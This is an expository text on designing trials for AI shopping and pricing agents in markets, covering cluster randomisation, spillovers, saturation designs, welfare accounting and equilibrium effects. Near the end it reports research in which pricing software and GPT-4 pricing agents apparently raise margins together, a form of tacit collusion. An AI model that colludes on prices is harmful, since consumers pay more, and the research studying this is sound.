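A company that wants to leave a new agent on for months can give it to everyone in some randomly chosen markets and keep the old agent in the others. With this market-level randomisation, participants compete only with others who have the same version, and no market switches back, so carryover is not a problem. But the design needs markets that trade little with one another, and enough of them for chance differences to average out. Drawing wider boundaries keeps more trade inside each market but leaves fewer markets to compare.

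### Drawing the boundaries

Assigning whole regions to treatment works best where distance limits trade between them. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, tested a recommendation system on Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off work shifts. They gave it to the whole prefecture of Aomori while nearby Iwate kept the old system. Few people would cross into another prefecture for a short restaurant shift, but many would work in the next town, so treated and control towns would have shared workers.

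When sellers ship nationwide, product categories are a better boundary than regions, and eBay's test of price guidance used them. A company can also group listings that the same buyers are likely to consider. In their Miami simulation, Holtz and Aral linked two Airbnb listings if they were within a mile of each other, had the same room type and differed by no more than one guest in capacity. They then used software to find groups with many links inside and few to listings outside, which produced 169 clusters averaging 52 listings.

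Airbnb's live fee test used browsing data instead. Software assigned each listing 16 numbers, chosen so that listings viewed in the same session had similar ones. It then repeatedly split the listings in two, and the researchers used clusters of at most 1,000 listings. Holtz and colleagues judge a set of clusters by the total interference between listings in different clusters. Nobody can observe this interference directly, so they estimate it from how often guests view a pair of listings in the same session. Clusters that are no better than random groups remove almost none of the bias.

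### How much leaks across

*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* measures leakage at LinkedIn, where a change to viewers' feeds also affects the creators whose posts they see. The engineers group each creator with their most frequent viewers, so that most of a creator's audience has the same version. Leakage is the share of views that come from people with the other version.

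Discarding every creator with more than 20% leakage worked badly. It removed 85% of creators but reduced overall leakage only from 30.0% to 28.7%, because the discarded creators' viewers also looked at the remaining ones. Discarding a few of the worst creators, reassigning their viewers and repeating the process worked better. After five rounds, leakage was 17.5% and 83% of the creators remained.

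In LinkedIn's job market, engineers first grouped employers who attract the same applicants, which reduced leakage from 15.3% to 6.7%. Two weeks later, leakage had risen to 8.5%. In a live test with different data and eligibility rules, leakage started at about 16%.

Leakage makes LinkedIn's effects look too small. If 80% of treated creators' views and 20% of control creators' views come from treated viewers, the test captures 60% of the effect, so the engineers divide the estimate by 0.6. The correction assumes each treated viewer adds the same amount. It would be wrong for competing sellers, because leakage between them usually makes the effect look too large.

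### Shopping agents that search everywhere

If shopping agents search more widely than people do, market boundaries based on human browsing could separate many more competing flats. Suppose that a flat loses ten bookings when only its price rises, but regains six when all its competitors' prices rise too. A full rollout would then lose each flat four bookings. If 90% of a flat's competitors are in its cluster, a cluster test shows a loss of 4.6 (10 − 0.9 × 6), which is close to the full-rollout effect. If buyers start using agents that compare flats across the whole city, and only 30% of competitors are in the cluster, the same test shows a loss of 8.2.

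Product categories could fail in the same way, because an agent asked to find a birthday present for under £30 might compare products from a dozen categories. These examples are inferences. Agents that search less than people do would cause less leakage.

A company can log the listings each agent considers before a purchase to see which ones agents compare, then build clusters from those logs instead of from human browsing data. If the agents compare nearly everything, the only cluster with little leakage may be the entire platform, in which case the company would need a different design.

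### Why 20,000 participants can be worth 393

People in the same market share its weather, holidays and local economy, so their outcomes are correlated. If each market has *m* participants and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, assigning whole markets multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by

1 + (m − 1)r

compared with the same number of independent participants. With 20 markets of 1,000 participants and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. The 20,000 participants therefore carry about as much information as 20,000 / 50.95 = 393 independent ones. The smallest effect the test can reliably detect is about seven times as large (the square root of 50.95).

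Recruiting more people in the same markets adds little information. With 10,000 participants in each market, the total rises to 200,000, but they provide only as much information as 399 independent participants. Doubling the number of markets to 40 doubles the information, to the equivalent of 785 independent participants.

Assigning whole markets to treatment reduces precision much less when there are many small markets. Airbnb's cluster test had three times as many listings as its ordinary test and nearly the same standard error, which implies that clustering multiplied the variance by about 2.6 for a given number of listings. Because the clusters averaged 328 listings, this means the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster was only about 0.005 after the researchers adjusted for earlier bookings. A company testing an agent in 20 cities can't expect the same precision.

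### Getting more from a few markets

With few markets, random assignment can easily produce unequal groups. Suppose a company has two cities that each sell about 1,000 items a day and two towns that each sell about 100. If it picks two of the four at random for the new agent, there is a one-in-three chance that both cities end up in the same group. It can prevent this by pairing the cities with each other and the towns with each other, then tossing a coin in each pair to decide which one gets the new agent.

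Holtz and Aral paired their Airbnb clusters by characteristics such as reviews, number of beds, location and the share of private rooms. Even so, clustering made their estimates significantly noisier. Pairing assumes the chosen characteristics predict the outcome. Two towns with similar flats may still have very different summer bookings if only one hosts a festival.

When only one or two markets can have the new agent, a company can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of untreated markets that matches the treated market's history. Suppose a city's monthly sales were 100, 110 and 120 before the test, while sales were 80, 90 and 100 in one untreated city and 120, 130 and 140 in another. The average of the two untreated cities matches the treated city exactly. If they then sell 106 and 150 during the test, their average gives an estimate of 128 for the treated city without the agent.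 Actual sales of 134 would suggest that the agent added six.

This assumes that the mix of untreated cities would have kept matching the treated city without the new agent, and that the agent did not affect those untreated cities. The second assumption can fail because the most similar cities are often neighbours, which are also the most likely to share customers. A match over a long period before the test is more convincing, since many different mixes can fit three months of data.

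Permutation tests, like Liu and Zhong's exact test for switchbacks, need fewer assumptions. When a company assigns whole markets to treatment, it relabels markets instead of sections of time, using every assignment the original draw could have produced. The test is exact even with few markets, as long as the company chose the treated ones at random.

But it can't make up for having too few markets. There are 20 ways to split six markets into three treated and three control, so the smallest possible p-value is 5%. With one of each, as in the Timee trial, it is 50%, no matter how many workers the platform has. Sekiya and colleagues instead compared the change in Aomori with the change in Iwate. This assumes that the two prefectures would have changed by the same amount without the new system, so a local event in either could look like an effect of the system.

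### Assigning adoption shares

A two-stage design first assigns each market an adoption share, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and then randomly chooses that share of its participants to receive the new agent. The table applies this design to the earlier market of 100 buyers and 50 items, where the new agent's only advantage is speed. The figures for 25% and 75% are invented to fit that example.

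| Adoption share | Items per treated buyer | Items per control buyer | Private advantage | Effect on bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.50 | – | – |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.36 | +0.56 | −0.14 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 | −0.30 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.08 | +0.56 | −0.42 |
| 100% | 0.50 | – | – | – |

Comparing treated and control buyers within a market gives the private advantage at that market's share of treated buyers. Comparing control buyers in partly treated markets with buyers in the 0% markets gives the effect on bystanders. Comparing the 100% markets with the 0% markets gives the full-rollout effect, which is zero here.

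The private advantage is the easiest to measure precisely, because buyers in the same market face the same conditions. The other two quantities require comparisons between markets, so their precision is limited by the number of markets. With 20 markets and five treatment shares, only four markets have each share.

*Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (Demiroglu, 2026) used simulated markets to check why the shares need to vary. Each market had four, six or eight firms, whose software learned by trial and error how much to produce. Some firms received a subsidy. In four-firm markets with half the firms subsidised, the private advantage was about 151 units of profit. Subsidising every firm raised each one's profit by only 46 units, because they all produced more and the price fell.

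If half the firms in every market had the subsidy, the second figure could not be estimated from the data. When the subsidy was assigned at random and the share varied across markets (25%, 50% or 75%), the best methods estimated that figure to within 10%. They had no markets at 0% or 100%, so they extended a straight line beyond the observed shares, which is risky if the effect changes sharply near full adoption. The simulation also used 300 markets at a time, far more than most companies have.

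*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) adapts permutation tests to bystander effects. To compare treatment shares of 20% and 60%, the test uses only untreated people and reshuffles the shares among whole markets. With two markets at each share, only six arrangements are possible, so the p-value can't fall below 17%. The test assumes that markets do not affect each other, and that only the number of treated people in a market matters, not which people they are. The second assumption may fail if one seller is much larger than the rest.

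*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used a similar design with an AI system, though not in a market for scarce goods. Two-thirds of the doctors saw some patients with access to a chatbot and some without, while the remaining third saw only patients without access. Comparing the patients without access across the two groups of doctors shows whether doctors change how they treat everyone after seeing patients who have used the chatbot.

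### Jobs gained and jobs displaced in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known two-stage experiment in a competitive market. The experiment tested a French programme in which private agencies gave unemployed graduates under 30 a personal adviser and regular meetings. The risk was that these graduates would take jobs that others would have filled.

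The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five with similar populations. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each share (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) and offered the programme to that share of the area's eligible job seekers. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. Eight months later, 37.6% of those in the 0% areas had a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or one of at least six months.

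The table shows the effects on having a stable job, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Share offered the programme | Advantage over others in the same area | Effect on those not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +2.4 (2.1) | −1.2 (1.5) |
| 50% | −0.5 (2.2) | −2.6 (1.8) |
| 75% | +3.9 (2.8) | −3.9 (2.5) |
| All shares above zero, pooled | +2.5 (1.2) | −2.1 (1.3) |

An ordinary trial would have shown the gain of 2.5 points. But compared with people in the 0% areas, those offered the programme gained only 0.3 points (standard error 1.1), because most of their advantage came from other people doing worse. The estimated losses to people not offered the programme grow with the share offered it, as you would expect if people were competing for a limited number of jobs, but the differences between shares could easily be due to chance. The pooled loss is significant only at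 the 10% level.

The full-rollout effect, which matters most for a launch, is the difference between the 100% and 0% areas. The estimate was a gain of 2.0 points (standard error 1.4), with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 4.7. Even with 47 areas at each share, the experiment couldn't rule out either no effect at full rollout or a larger effect than the ordinary comparison showed.

Displacement was much clearer where jobs were scarce. Among people in high-unemployment areas who entered the experiment in its last months, as the 2008 recession took hold, those not offered the programme lost 7.7 points (standard error 3.0). Elsewhere, they lost 0.9 points (standard error 1.4).

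Crépon and colleagues also estimated the programme's effect on the number of people with stable jobs. Only 43% of the unemployed people offered the programme joined it. For every 1,000 who joined, 36 more had stable jobs after eight months, but 48 fewer of the about 2,300 untreated people in the same areas had one. The apparent net loss of 12 jobs is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the researchers had ignored displacement, they would have estimated a gain of 57 jobs per 1,000 participants.

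The 100% areas were also far from full adoption across the labour market, because eligible graduates made up, on average, only 19% of young people looking for the same kind of work. Moving from a 25% area to a 75% area therefore raised the share of competitors offered the programme by only 9.5 percentage points. In their slides *Job Placement and Displacement*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) asked whether they had "the right labor market". They had no data on ineligible job seekers, some of whom may also have lost jobs.

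A company with a fifth of a city's shoppers would probably have the same problem. If it gave all its customers a new shopping agent, only 20% of the city's shoppers would have it, so the result would not show what happens when competitors' customers have similar agents. This is an inference from the French design.

### Building isolated copies of a market

A platform without natural boundaries could create some by randomly dividing its buyers and sellers into separate copies of the market. Buyers could trade only with sellers in their own copy, which would remove leakage. A large platform could create a hundred copies and give half of them the new agent.

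But each copy has less choice than the original. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* argues that removing items from a buyer's search mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of a smaller selection. If each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer, the best of ten is worth 91 on average, but the best of five is worth 83. An agent that is good at searching widely would have fewer offers to search, so the test could understate its value.

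Smaller copies of a market can also have weaker competition. In Demiroglu's simulation, subsidising everyone raised each firm's profit by 19.2 in markets of eight firms and by 45.6 in markets of four with the same total demand. Splitting an eight-firm market in two would also halve the demand in each copy, so the gain there would be half of 45.6, or 22.8, which is still about a fifth higher than in the full market.

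Closed copies also exclude outside rivals. When the retailer in the earlier example raised all its prices from £20 to £21, each group of products lost two sales and gained £18 in profit. Those two customers may have gone to another shop, which they couldn't do in a closed copy. If they bought at £21 instead, the copy would show a gain of £60 (60 × £21 − 60 × £20), more than three times the true gain.

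Project Deal ran four copies of its market without thinning any of them, because every participant's agent traded in all four. This was possible only because just one run counted. The copies also had no outside rivals.

*Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* proposes a design that keeps the whole market open. Everyone sees the same items at the same prices, but one group of users sees treated items at the top of the list and another sees untreated items there. In simulations based on Expedia hotel searches, this design was less biased than randomising clusters, even when the clusters were cleanly separated. It depends on people paying most attention to the top of the list. A shopping agent that reads the whole list would see essentially the same market in both groups, so the test could miss the effect entirely, though this too is an inference.

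### How long must the trial run?

The trial has to last long enough to capture the slowest response that matters to the launch decision. Buyers may respond within days. Software can change prices within minutes but may take far longer to learn which prices work. Sellers may need months to open or close.

Suppose ten sellers each earn £10 a day, and a new pricing agent raises this to £15. A one-month trial would show a gain of £5 a day per seller. But if £10 is enough to attract new sellers, others will enter until 15 sellers share the same £150 a day and each earns £10 again. A long enough trial would show no lasting gain in profit per seller.

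Even a long trial may miss changes in the number of sellers if sellers know the trial is temporary. Few would rent a warehouse in a treated city if the new agent might disappear in six months. A company can still learn something by tracking how many sellers join and leave each market, but even if none join during the trial, some might after a permanent launch.

Outcomes also settle at different speeds. During Timee's one-month trial, the new system increased the number of shifts filled through recommendations, but the average number of workers following each job did not detectably change. Sekiya and colleagues expected this because workers build up their lists of favourite jobs gradually. The researchers used simulations to study what might happen later.

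Demiroglu ran each simulated market for 20,000 rounds, 17,500 of them after the subsidy began, and measured profits only in the last 500. Even then, firms were still changing their preferred output in about a quarter to a third of the markets.

In France, the advantage in stable jobs fell from 2.5 points after eight months to 1.0 after 12 (standard error 1.2), and the loss to bystanders fell from 2.1 points to 0.1. The programme had mostly helped some people find work sooner while others waited longer. The trial needed measurements at both times to detect the displacement and show that both effects shrank.

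A longer experiment also leaves more time for market boundaries to leak, as they did at LinkedIn within two weeks, and for outside events to interfere. In July 2008, the French government offered the agencies a more profitable contract to help job seekers. The agencies largely stopped running the experimental programme, and some people in its control group began enrolling in the new one, so Crépon and colleagues had to exclude the last three monthly groups of job seekers from their analysis.

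## Can a trial show who gains and who loses?

Crépon and colleagues could add up jobs gained and jobs lost because they counted every stable job equally. In most markets people gain and lose different things, so economists convert these gains and losses into money. Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price, and seller profit is the price minus the seller's costs. Welfare is the sum of the two. The price cancels out, leaving what the purchase is worth to the buyer minus the seller's costs.

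Suppose a second-hand bike is worth £60 to a buyer and £30 to its owner, and the buyer's AI agent haggles the price down from £50 to £40.

| | Consumer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of £50 | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| Price of £40 | £20 | £10 | £30 |

The £10 the buyer saves is a transfer, because the seller loses the same amount. But if the two would never have found each other without the agent, the sale creates a combined gain of £30, whatever the price.

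If a platform takes a commission, its revenue should also be included in the total gains and losses. Otherwise, money gained by the platform would look like a loss to the whole market. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) counts platform revenue alongside consumer surplus and seller profits in simulated markets where an AI agent chooses for the consumer. When only the sellers tried to exploit the agent's biases, consumer surplus was 9.6% higher than in the baseline. Sellers could exploit those biases only if the platform also distorted its ranking.

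Sales are a poor measure of welfare. Suppose a sales agent persuades somebody to pay £50 for the bike when it is worth only £40 to them. The seller gains £20 and total welfare rises by £10, but the buyer is £10 worse off. Savings leave out quality. An agent that buys a £15 kettle instead of a £25 one saves £10, but its owner is £2 worse off if the better kettle was worth £12 more to them. Satisfaction reflects what people missed only if they notice it, and in Project Deal people with the weaker agent seemed not to notice.

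Average consumer surplus can also hide losses to some consumers. In the theoretical model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, some consumers who switch products because of a shopping agent are worse off, and their losses can outweigh other consumers' gains.

### Half the renters get an assistant

Huang and Xiao's *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (October 2026) tracks gains and losses in a simulated car-rental market. Language models play the renters, their assistants and six competing sellers.

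The sellers advertise cars at about $70 a day, although each rented day costs them $80, and make up the difference with two fees. One is a refuelling charge of up to $15, which the renter can avoid by spending an hour filling the tank. The other is a pre-selected add-on of up to $12, which the renter pays for unless somebody cancels it online before a deadline that is hard to find in the contract. An assistant can cancel the add-on but can't fill the tank. A renter who fails to get a car spends $120 on taxis.

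Each market has 200 renters. Half get an assistant, and a tenth are bystanders who never get one. One type of assistant only gives advice. The "executing" type can cancel the add-on for the renter once the renter has approved its plan, so it is closer to an AI agent. Sellers can't see who has an assistant. They choose their fees and how prominently to show them, and can make cancelling harder, for example by requiring a phone call. They also set a daily rate within 10% of a pricing tool's recommendation.

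Huang and Xiao first ran each market for eight periods without assistants. They then copied it into six branches and ran each branch for another 24 periods with the same renters, days and random draws. Only some branches had assistants, and in some the sellers had to keep the prices and policies they had when the market was copied. Comparing branches separates the effect of the assistants from the effect of the sellers' reactions.

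Across 30 markets, executing assistants cut adopters' spending by $13.7 a day when sellers could not adapt. When sellers could adapt, the saving was $8.7 over the last eight periods. Sellers had raised the daily rate by $4.4 and recovered about 55% (±31 percentage points) of the fee revenue they had lost.

Bystanders seemed likely to spend more as a result, because they faced the higher rate without any help. Huang and Xiao had forecast an increase of $3.6 a day, using a simpler simulation in which renters, assistants and sellers followed fixed rules based on the language models' measured behaviour. In the full simulation, the estimated increase was only $0.38, with a 95% interval of about $0.94 either side. Sellers had cut their fees while raising the rate, and lower fees help all renters. The share of rentals in which bystanders paid for the add-on also fell by 30 percentage points.

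This result depends on all 30 markets. The first ten showed an increase of $1.71, plus or minus $1.61, a range that just excludes zero. The next 20 showed a decrease of $0.28, plus or minus $1.14. A study that stopped at ten could have reported a burden on bystanders that later data did not support.

### What an ordinary trial would have found

A short trial would measure savings similar to those with frozen seller prices, because sellers would not have had time to change their prices. On the first day with assistants, adopters saved $13.3, almost as much as when seller prices were frozen.

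A small trial has the same problem however long it runs. Huang and Xiao calculate that if half the renters stop paying for the add-on, sellers have to raise the daily rate by $5 to break even. If only 1% stopped, the same formula gives an increase of 10 cents, so sellers would hardly react to the trial.

Even a long trial covering half the market could fail to show who bears the cost. The table compares the forecast with the full simulation, in dollars per renter per day.

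| | Forecast | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the daily rate | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| Adopters' saving after sellers adapt | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Bystanders' extra spending | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gap between adopters and bystanders | 9.2 | 9.1 |

The last row adds the adopters' saving to the bystanders' extra spending, which is what an ordinary comparison of the two groups would measure. That comparison would show a benefit of about $9 in both markets, even though bystanders pay an extra $3.6 a day in one and almost nothing extra in the other. Telling these two cases apart requires markets without assistants, like the 0% markets in a two-stage design.

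About $5.0 of the $8.7 gain came from lower bills. If an add-on was worth nothing to the renter and cost nothing to provide, avoiding its fee only transfers money from the seller to the renter. The other $3.7 came from fewer days without a car, which fell from 14.8% to 0.2% of adopters' days. A rented car costs the seller $80 to provide. If the $120 taxi fare reflects what the taxis cost to run, each day a renter gets a car instead of taking taxis saves $40 in real resources, however the renter and seller divide it. This accounting is an inference, because Huang and Xiao report spending and revenue but not welfare.

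### How far the simulation reaches

Who paid depended heavily on the sellers. In another version of the market, a second family of language models played every role, and bystanders saved $4.7 a day, plus or minus $2.0. When Huang and Xiao changed only the sellers' model, sellers charged no fees 87% of the time. Across seven versions of the market, bystanders tended to do worse where they had been paying higher fees before the assistants were introduced. Only the forecast's burden and the bystanders' saving with the second family were distinguishable from zero.

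The simulated renters were also unlike people. They read contract terms on 82.5% of days, while a field study found that between 0.1% and 1% of human shoppers opened the terms of a software licence. Yet the simulated renters cancelled the add-on in time in only 36% of rentals. The model failed a realism check that Huang and Xiao had set in advance, and they describe its renters as "readers who under-execute". Advice alone raised timely cancellation to 93%, compared with 97% when assistants carried out the plan themselves. Advice worked this well because the simulated renters reliably followed a plan once they had approved it, which people might not do.

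The simulation shows that sellers' reactions can change who gains, but it can't establish how much of the saving real adopters would keep or whether real bystanders would lose money. Its renters, assistants and sellers all ran on open-weight models, and stronger models might behave differently. Prices were also still moving by about $2.1 a period at the end, so even the $8.7 saving may not last.

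### When a more accurate buyer is worse for consumers

A shopping agent that picks the best offer more often can still leave buyers worse off on average, though companies often judge agents by this measure. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) gives an example with three options worth 100, 99 and 0 to a buyer after subtracting the price. An agent that picks the best option 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise earns the buyer 90 on average, while one that picks the best option 80% of the time and the second-best otherwise earns 99.8.

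Sellers' reactions are another reason. Ning built an artificial market with two sellers of subscriptions. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three descriptions of the same charges, some harder to follow than others, so there are 81 possible combinations of the two sellers' choices. A fairly small language model is given the value of each service, reads both contracts, and buys one or neither.

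Payments cancel out of welfare here too. But Ning subtracts a small charge for computing from consumer surplus and a small charge for a complicated description from seller profit.

In one version of the buyer, the model turns each contract into a formula, and ordinary software calculates the totals and picks the better offer. In the other version, the model receives the correct totals and makes the choice itself.

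| | Calculator | Correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 84.00% | 68.57% |
| Consumer surplus, all 81 combinations equally likely | 31.43 | 26.47 |
| Consumer surplus, sellers respond to incentives | 32.92 | 53.06 |

The middle row is like a benchmark on a fixed set of offers, and the calculator does better there. For the bottom row, Ning found the stable patterns of seller behaviour, in which neither seller could earn more by changing its own choice, and used the one that is worst for consumers. In that row, the less accurate buyer does much better.

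The likely reason is that the calculator's remaining mistakes made high prices profitable. In one scenario, the model left out some charges and got totals of 129 and 162 instead of 166.8 and 288. The software did the sums correctly but chose a service with a surplus of 60 over one with a surplus of 121.2. When the rival's markup was 4, a seller that cut its own markup from 4 to 0 would see its profit fall from 28.23 to 20.40 if it faced the calculator, but rise from 31.87 to 34.20 if it faced the buyer with correct totals.

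More reasoning did not solve the problem. On a subset of 12 scenarios, an unaided model with a long reasoning budget picked the best option most often, 86.93% of the time, but its worst-case consumer surplus was −4.25. The worst-case surplus was 18.14 with the calculator and 32.92 with correct totals, although the buyer with correct totals picked the best option only 61.42% of the time.

Most of the consumers' gain was a transfer from sellers. Consumer surplus was 20.14 higher with correct totals than with the calculator, but seller profits were 14.51 lower, so welfare rose by about 5.6. This figure excludes the cost of producing and checking the totals, which the experiment supplied for free.

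No real seller adjusted a price in this study. The ranking is also uncertain, because the difference in consumer surplus ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 when Ning repeatedly resampled the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that accuracy on a fixed set of offers does not determine how well consumers do once sellers respond.

### Separating the direct effect from the price effect

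A company can't hold sellers' behaviour fixed in a real market, but it may be able to estimate how much of an agent's effect works through prices. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2023) splits the effect into two parts. The direct effect is how much a participant's outcome changes when they get the agent and market prices stay the same. The indirect effect is how much everyone else's outcomes change because that participant's behaviour moves prices. One participant barely moves a price, but the change affects everyone, so the total indirect effect can be as large as the direct one.

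An ordinary test estimates the direct effect. It misses the indirect effect because treated and control participants face the same prices, so any change in price cancels out of the comparison.

For a single product, the indirect effect is

(change in average outcome per £1 rise in price) × (extra demand from the agent) / (fall in excess demand per £1 rise in price)

Excess demand is the amount buyers want to buy minus the amount sellers want to sell. The last two terms give the price rise needed to rebalance supply and demand, and the first term converts that rise into gains or losses.

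Suppose half the buyers in a market have a shopping agent. At the current price, the agent gives its user £3 more surplus and makes them want 0.2 more items. Each £1 rise in price reduces excess demand by 0.1 items per buyer, so the extra demand would push the price up by 0.2 / 0.1 = £2. Buyers purchase one item each on average, so a £1 rise costs them about £1. The indirect effect is therefore −£2, and adding the direct effect of £3 gives a total of £1.

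This sum is a rate of change. Raising the adoption share from 50% to 51% would raise buyers' average surplus by about 1p. But sellers receive what buyers lose through the higher price, so total welfare would rise by about 3p per buyer. In this example, the ordinary test's £3 overstates the benefit to buyers threefold but is about right for buyers and sellers together.

### Learning from ten-pence price changes

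An ordinary test can measure the £3, if the company knows what purchases are worth to buyers, and the 0.2 extra items. It can't measure how people respond to price, because everyone faces the same one. Munro and colleagues therefore add a second randomisation:

1. Toss a coin for each participant to decide who gets the agent.
2. Toss another coin to raise or lower that participant's price by a small amount, such as 10p, perhaps by changing a fee.
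3. Compare participants who faced the higher price with those who faced the lower one.

Suppose excess demand is 0.02 items lower and surplus is 20p lower in the higher-price group. The prices differ by 20p, so a £1 rise would reduce excess demand by 0.1 items and surplus by £1. These are the figures used in the formula. The price increases and decreases average out, so the overall price in a large market stays almost the same. If the market has several products, the company tosses a separate coin for each product.

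Small price changes produce small responses, so the indirect effect is harder to measure precisely. In the theory, the price changes must also shrink as the market grows. If they shrink in proportion to 1/n^0.3, where n is the number of participants, halving the error in the indirect effect takes 32 times as many participants, compared with four times as many for the direct effect.

The method rests on several assumptions:

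- The company assigns the agent at random, and every participant has some chance of being in either group.
- Participants affect one another only through market prices.
- Prices balance supply and demand, and only one set of prices does so.
- Average demand and average outcomes change smoothly as prices change.

Munro and colleagues did not test AI agents, so we can only infer how well these assumptions suit them. Treated agents affect others through more than prices when flats fill up, products compete for places in the search results or agents learn from shared data. In Project Deal, each pair of agents negotiated its own price, so there was no market price to estimate. Prices that are still adjusting, like those in the car-rental simulation, may not balance supply and demand.

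AI agents could also break the smoothness assumption, as they could in Johari and colleagues' price theorem. If thousands of shopping agents run on the same model and all stop buying at exactly £20, a 10p change around £20 would make buyers look extremely sensitive to price, while the same change around £18 would make them look almost indifferent.

Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, find that the price method can still recover the part of the effect that works through prices when participants also affect their neighbours or contacts directly. But adding this part to the direct effect leaves out these local effects.

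### Why a small change does not predict full rollout

Together, the direct and indirect effects show what happens when adoption rises slightly above its level in the trial. Full rollout is a much larger increase, and the effect may change as adoption rises.

Suppose buyers' average surplus is £(4p − 3p²) higher when a share p of them has the agent than when nobody does. The full-rollout effect is £4 − £3 = £1. The method measures the slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, which is £3.40 at 10% adoption, £1 at 50% and −£1.40 at 90%. The estimate at 50% matches the full-rollout effect only because of the curve's particular shape, and a company wouldn't know that shape in advance.

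The slope is still useful for deciding whether to expand a little further. In this example it reaches zero at two-thirds adoption, where buyers are £1.33 better off on average than without the agent. Giving the agent to everyone would reduce that gain to £1. A company that repeated the measurement as it expanded could see when further expansion stopped helping buyers on average, even if the agent still helped each new user.

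### Markets that follow known rules

In centralised markets, such as ad auctions, school admissions and ticket lotteries, a fixed rule determines who gets what. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) shows that researchers who know the rule can use it in place of the random price changes. The method adjusts each participant's outcome for the loss their allocation causes other people.

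Suppose 400 people enter a lottery for 200 concert tickets, and each of them values a ticket at £20 more than its price. An AI agent automatically enters its user as well, even though the user values a ticket at only £10 more than its price. The user wins about half the time, for an average gain of £5. Each time they win, somebody who valued the ticket at £20 above its price misses out, so the other entrants lose an average of £10 between them. Total welfare falls by £5 on average, although an ordinary test would show that the agent benefits its user.

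To find the total effect, the company subtracts £20 from the outcome of everyone who won a ticket. The new entrant's adjusted outcome is then £10 − £20 = −£10 after winning and zero after losing, or −£5 on average. The difference between the treated and control groups' adjusted averages gives the effect of slightly higher adoption on everybody.

If a cutoff, such as a minimum exam score, decides who gets a place, the person who loses a place is the one who only just qualified. The company can estimate what the place was worth by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff. Some auctions need a further adjustment because a higher bid also reduces the chance that rivals bidding above the reserve price will win.

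Arkhangelsky and Rutgers assume that the researcher sees everyone's applications or bids, and that nobody changes theirs because more rivals have the treatment. A bidding agent that adjusts its bids to its rivals' behaviour would violate the second assumption. Their result also covers only small changes. A full rollout could move the cutoffs so far that people receive places they could never have had during the trial, and the trial would provide no data on how those people fare in them.

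*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) estimates the full-rollout effect under stricter conditions. Participants must have no reason to misstate what they want, and the researcher must be able to calculate the value of an outcome from who gets what. The researcher can then use the treated participants' bids or applications to represent what everyone would submit at full rollout, and the controls' to represent what everyone would submit without the treatment. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researcher can run the market's rule on each set and compare the results.

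Munro applied this to Chile's school admissions, using data on families who reported whether they had received government information about school quality. Families did not receive it at random, so the analysis had to adjust for differences between those who did and those who did not. When the analysis ignored competition for places, the information appeared to raise low-income families' access to good schools by nearly 1.5 percentage points. The estimated gain from informing every family was only 0.5 points, because good schools were often full. Informing only families chosen by a targeting rule would have raised access by 1.8 points.

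## Can a trial detect harms that appear only when many firms use such agents?

Some harms barely exist until most firms have the agent, so measuring the effect of slightly higher adoption can miss them. The best real-market example is German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In Assad's earlier working paper, margins in two-station markets rose 28% when both stations adopted and did not change when only one did.

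The researchers inferred when stations adopted the software from abrupt changes in how they set prices. Because adoption was not randomised, the researchers used decisions at brand headquarters to separate the software's effect from each station's own reasons for adopting it. The software also predates pricing agents built on language models, so applying the result to them is an inference.

### Why a 5% trial passes the agent

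Suppose 1,000 towns have two petrol stations each, and a company gives a new pricing agent to randomly chosen stations. Margins rise by 28% in towns where both stations have it and stay the same everywhere else. If a share p of stations use the agent, both stations have it in a fraction p² of towns, so the average margin rises by 28p² percent.

| Adoption share | Towns where both stations have the agent | Average rise in margins |
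|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.07% |
| 20% | 40 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 250 | 7% |
| 80% | 640 | 17.9% |

No ordinary trial could detect a rise of 0.07%. A straight line extended from the slope measured at 5% adoption would predict a rise of 2.2% at 80%, about an eighth of the true figure.

The company could learn much more from the same 100 agents by giving them to both stations in 50 towns. Those towns would show the full 28%, and a two-stage design could add towns where only one station has the agent.

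Firms may also stop short of high adoption. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people decided whether to let an algorithm set their prices. When participants handed over the decision completely, prices were higher at first but fell in later rounds. Some participants undercut the algorithm's prices and others kept overriding its advice, which discouraged further adoption. The researchers suggest treating this result as a lower bound on the risk, because firms that expect such algorithms to be profitable would adopt them more readily.

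### Two language models set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested what happens when both firms in a simulated market use a language model. A separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price in each of 300 periods. Each agent received its costs, as well as both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods. It also wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

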